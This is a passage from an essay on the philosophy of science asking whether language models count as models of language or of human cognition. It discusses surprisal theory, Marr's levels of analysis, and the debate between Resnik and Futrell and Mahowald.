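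A model can also be useful before anyone understands its target. Hasok Chang, a historian of science, found that people had precise and reliable thermometers before they knew with confidence what thermometers measured. Ladyman and Nefdt conclude that a language model may capture the modal structure of language even though linguists disagree about what a language is.

The comparison also suggests a test. Two good thermometers in the same bath should give the same reading, and people can check this without a theory of heat. Similarly, language models trained on different collections of English text should agree on whatever belongs to English in general. They would probably all give "the keys are" a higher probability than "the keys is". But a model trained on newspapers and one trained on phone calls would give different probabilities for how a sentence begins. So language models may work like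 thermometers for some features of a language and not for others.

Ladyman and Nefdt point to three features of human language as evidence that real models capture more than surface patterns. One is the nesting of phrases inside other phrases, which researchers test with experiments on verb agreement. Another is compositionality, by which the meaning of a phrase depends on its parts and how they fit together. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested this with an invented set of commands, in which "jump twice" means JUMP JUMP. A network that has learned "jump" and "walk twice" should work out "jump twice" even if that combination was not in its training data. Early results were mixed, but transformers have since improved considerably on such tests.

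The third feature is implied meaning. Understanding a hint, for example, seems to require some idea of what the speaker knows and wants. Several studies found that GPT models did well on tests of this ability, though Ladyman and Nefdt warn that the models' training text may have included the tests.

These results support a modest conclusion, and Ladyman and Nefdt draw one, placing language models "somewhere between Ptolemy's and Kepler's models of the solar system". But the lower end of that scale is easy to reach. A trigram model predicts new text better than chance, so it also captures some modal structure, as does the weather program with its two rainfall figures. Calling a language model a scientific model in this sense therefore means little more than that it predicts something.

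What is probable in a language also differs from what its grammar allows, so researchers need minimal pairs to learn about grammar from a model's probabilities. Users of Ptolemy's model did not have this problem, because it directly predicted the positions they wanted to know.

### Whether prediction explains anything

In 2023 Evelina Leivada and colleagues argued that language models hardly explain anything about language, largely because nobody can see clearly how they work. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij, whom Ladyman and Nefdt quote, similarly objects that such a model can summarise the regularities in data but does not explain why they are there.

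Critics have used Ptolemy to make the same point. A planet's path can be written as a sum of circular motions,

z(t) = r₁e^(iω₁t) + r₂e^(iω₂t) + r₃e^(iω₃t) + …,

where each term is a point going round a circle of radius r at speed ω. With enough circles, the formula can trace almost any path as closely as anyone likes. It could fit a planet that moved in a square, so a good fit does not reveal why real planets move as they do. Futrell and Mahowald report that critics regard neural networks in the same way.

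The complaint is right about explanation, but such a model can still be informative. If circles fitted to a planet's past positions also predict next year's positions, the planet's motion must be regular, and the model has captured that regularity without explaining what produces it.

Research on reading shows how far prediction can go. According to surprisal theory, the effort of reading a word grows with how unexpected the word is:

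effort = k × −log₂ P(word | preceding words),

where k is a constant. After "The children went outside to", suppose "play" has a probability of 1/2 and "argue" a probability of 1/32. The first has one bit of surprisal and the second has five, so "argue" should take five times as much of this extra effort. The probabilities ought to be the reader's own, but nobody can observe those, so researchers use a language model's instead.

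Nair and Phillips (2026), in *Across the Levels of Analysis*, accept that such estimates describe the general effect of predictability well in many languages and large datasets. But they list cases where the estimates fall short, including sentences that swap who did what to whom and sentences that lead readers into a wrong analysis, which they then have to correct. They also object that a language model's probabilities mix up whether a word is related in meaning to the words before it with whether a reader would expect it at that point.

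*Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) calls the idea that the model's probabilities approximate those in the reader's head the "cognitivist assumption". Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler gave good reason to doubt it in 2023, when they reported that larger language models predict human reading times less well than smaller ones. Larger models generally fit text better, so a language model can improve as a model of English text while getting worse as a model of the people who read it.

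*Surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) concludes that surprisal calculated in this way is not an explanation. Because the models are opaque, researchers cannot tell from a good fit which features of the reader's predictions matter. Most researchers also do not vary the details of the model's procedure, so they cannot learn whether those details matter. This criticism seems right about the studies it describes, but it applies to how researchers use the models. They could vary the training text or intervene in the network, as others have done to study grammar.

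Opacity alone also cannot disqualify a model. Medical researchers use mice as models without understanding everything that happens inside them. The philosopher Emily Sullivan, whom Ruyant discusses, sees the deeper problem as uncertainty about the link between a model and its target, which researchers can reduce by gathering evidence for the link. The evidence linking language models to text is much better than the evidence linking them to the human mind.

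### Language models as "model systems"

Researchers writing in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* disagree about the link between language models and the human mind. Futrell and Mahowald wrote there that language models "serve as model systems" for the study of language. Biologists use similar terms for animals, such as mice, that they study to learn about other species. Futrell and Mahowald, however, use research on vision as their precedent.

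In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered that cells at an early stage of visual processing respond to edges. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed that a network develops similar edge detectors if it has to represent images accurately with only a few units active at a time. Daniel Yamins and colleagues found in 2014 that a network trained to recognise objects had edge detectors in its early layers, and that its later layers corresponded to later stages of visual processing in primates. Engineers had developed this kind of network for practical purposes, but it helped to explain why the brain is organised as it is. Researchers still disagree about how well such networks model human vision.

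Futrell and Mahowald expect something similar for language because of the Contravariance Principle, which they take from Rosa Cao and Yamins. According to this principle, a hard problem, with many requirements to meet at once, has few solutions, so different systems that solve it will probably do so in similar ways. If each of three requirements independently rules out nine tenths of a thousand possible designs, only about one design will meet all three. Sorting a list of numbers is an easier problem, and programmers have dozens of ways to do it.

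### Marr's three levels

Philip Resnik, who earlier defined a language model as an approximation to a language, wrote one of the commentaries on the article. In *Are Language Models Models?* (Resnik, 2026), he argues that language models are not models of how people process language. His argument uses the three levels of explanation that the vision researcher David Marr set out in 1982.

The computational level covers what problem a system solves and why. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses, and the implementational level the physical parts that carry out those steps. *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020) uses language as an example. If the purpose of language is to structure thought, as Chomsky believes, the algorithm might build sentence trees, and the implementation would be the brain circuits that encode those trees. Someone who thinks language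 is for communication would start from a different problem and might look for a different algorithm.

Two systems can match at one level and differ at the next. Resnik mentions the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on), in which each number is the sum of the two before it. One program finds the thirtieth number by working up from the start, which takes 28 additions. Another works backwards, computing each of the two previous numbers separately by the same method. It repeats most of the work and takes 832,039 additions. Both print 832,040, so an observer could not tell the programs apart by their answers but could by timing them. Psychologists measure reading times for the same reason.

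Resnik considers the question settled at the implementational level, since the designers of neural networks gave up trying to copy the brain's biology long ago. Futrell and Mahowald admit that the differences are important, but they cite work that found similarities between transformers and theories of how people hold the earlier parts of a sentence in memory. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that algorithm and implementation are hard to separate in neural networks, so such similarities may not belong neatly to either level.

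The main dispute is about the algorithmic level. Resnik doubts that a shared problem leads to shared methods. Sharks and dolphins both catch prey, but sharks sense electric fields and dolphins use echoes. He also thinks that language, unlike recognising objects, is several distinct problems, which would undermine the argument from few solutions. If language consisted of four problems with five workable solutions each, there would be 625 workable combinations, and no reason to expect a brain and a network to arrive at the same one.

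Medical researchers choose animals that resemble humans in ways relevant to the disease they are studying. According to Resnik, they use mice to study tumours because mice share cancer-related gene pathways with humans, and ferrets to study influenza because ferrets' lungs are similar to ours. By this standard, language models could be good models for one question about human language and poor ones for another, and researchers would need evidence for each question.

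Resnik also imagines two aliens who read nearly everything ever written, become brilliant conversationalists and let scientists examine their brains. He asks why anyone would expect those brains to work like ours. His objection at the computational level is weaker. He argues that evolution is untidy, so a single elegant principle is unlikely to cover all of language. He adds that anyone who proposes such a principle must still explain how a brain carries it out in real time. The first point is a reason for caution, but the second, as Futrell and Mahowald note, is again about algorithms.

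In reply, Futrell and Mahowald accept the examples but draw a different lesson. They think that if dolphins were scientists and came across sharks whose brains were easy to study, the dolphins would learn a great deal from them, including what catching prey requires and which features of their own method are optional. Futrell and Mahowald would gladly study the aliens for the same reason.

### Disagreements about facts and about the word

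Some of this dispute is about facts, such as whether brains and language models use similar methods. Researchers can investigate that by comparing interventions in networks with recordings from brains. Another factual question is whether language is one hard problem or several. Futrell and Mahowald cite experiments from the 1990s as evidence that people process sounds, grammar and meaning together. That is some evidence against separate stages in the brain, but a system can use several kinds of information at once and still have a different method for each.

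The reply about sharks, by contrast, changes what "model" means. A dolphin scientist can learn something from a shark because it differs from a dolphin, but a medical researcher relies on a mouse because it resembles a human in the relevant way. If the mouse turned out to have quite different cancer genes, it would still be interesting, but it would no longer be a good guide to human tumours. In their argument from vision, Futrell and Mahowald promise similarity, but their reply about sharks requires only an instructive comparison. The reply gives a convincing reason to study language models, but it does not show that they are models of how people process language.

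Resnik requires a model to embody a theory and to have parts that correspond to parts of its target. Ladyman and Nefdt require much less, and say explicitly that a model need not represent causes or mechanisms. The earth-centred account of the planets meets their standard. It would fail Resnik's if the target were the mechanism that moves the planets, because its circles correspond to nothing in that mechanism. Neither standard is mistaken, but a language model that meets Ladyman and Nefdt's may still fail Resnik's.

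Resnik's earlier definition was also about something different, the distribution of text, while his commentary is about the human mind. He can therefore consistently call a language model a model of the first but not of the second. In their commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's article, Nefdt and Ladyman ask whether the patterns that language models find are in what people say or in people's heads. Futrell and Mahowald answer that a pattern can be real without matching any single mechanism. For example, most people believe that the moon is not made of cheese, although they may never have thought about it and may have nothing in their brains that corresponds to that particular belief. This is a good defence of grammatical concepts such as "subject", but it leaves open whether people and language models arrive at the patterns in the same way.

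In practice the two sides recommend much of the same research. Resnik accepts that psychologists can use language models as "tools", for example to generate plausible continuations of a sentence or to estimate how predictable a word is. He objects to calling them "model systems" partly because of how people in neighbouring fields will understand the term. A doctor who reads that a drug shrank tumours in mice can assume somebody has checked whether those tumours grow much as human ones do. A neuroscientist who reads that language models are model systems for human language may assume somebody has made a similar check, but nobody has done so for most of what happens when people understand a sentence.
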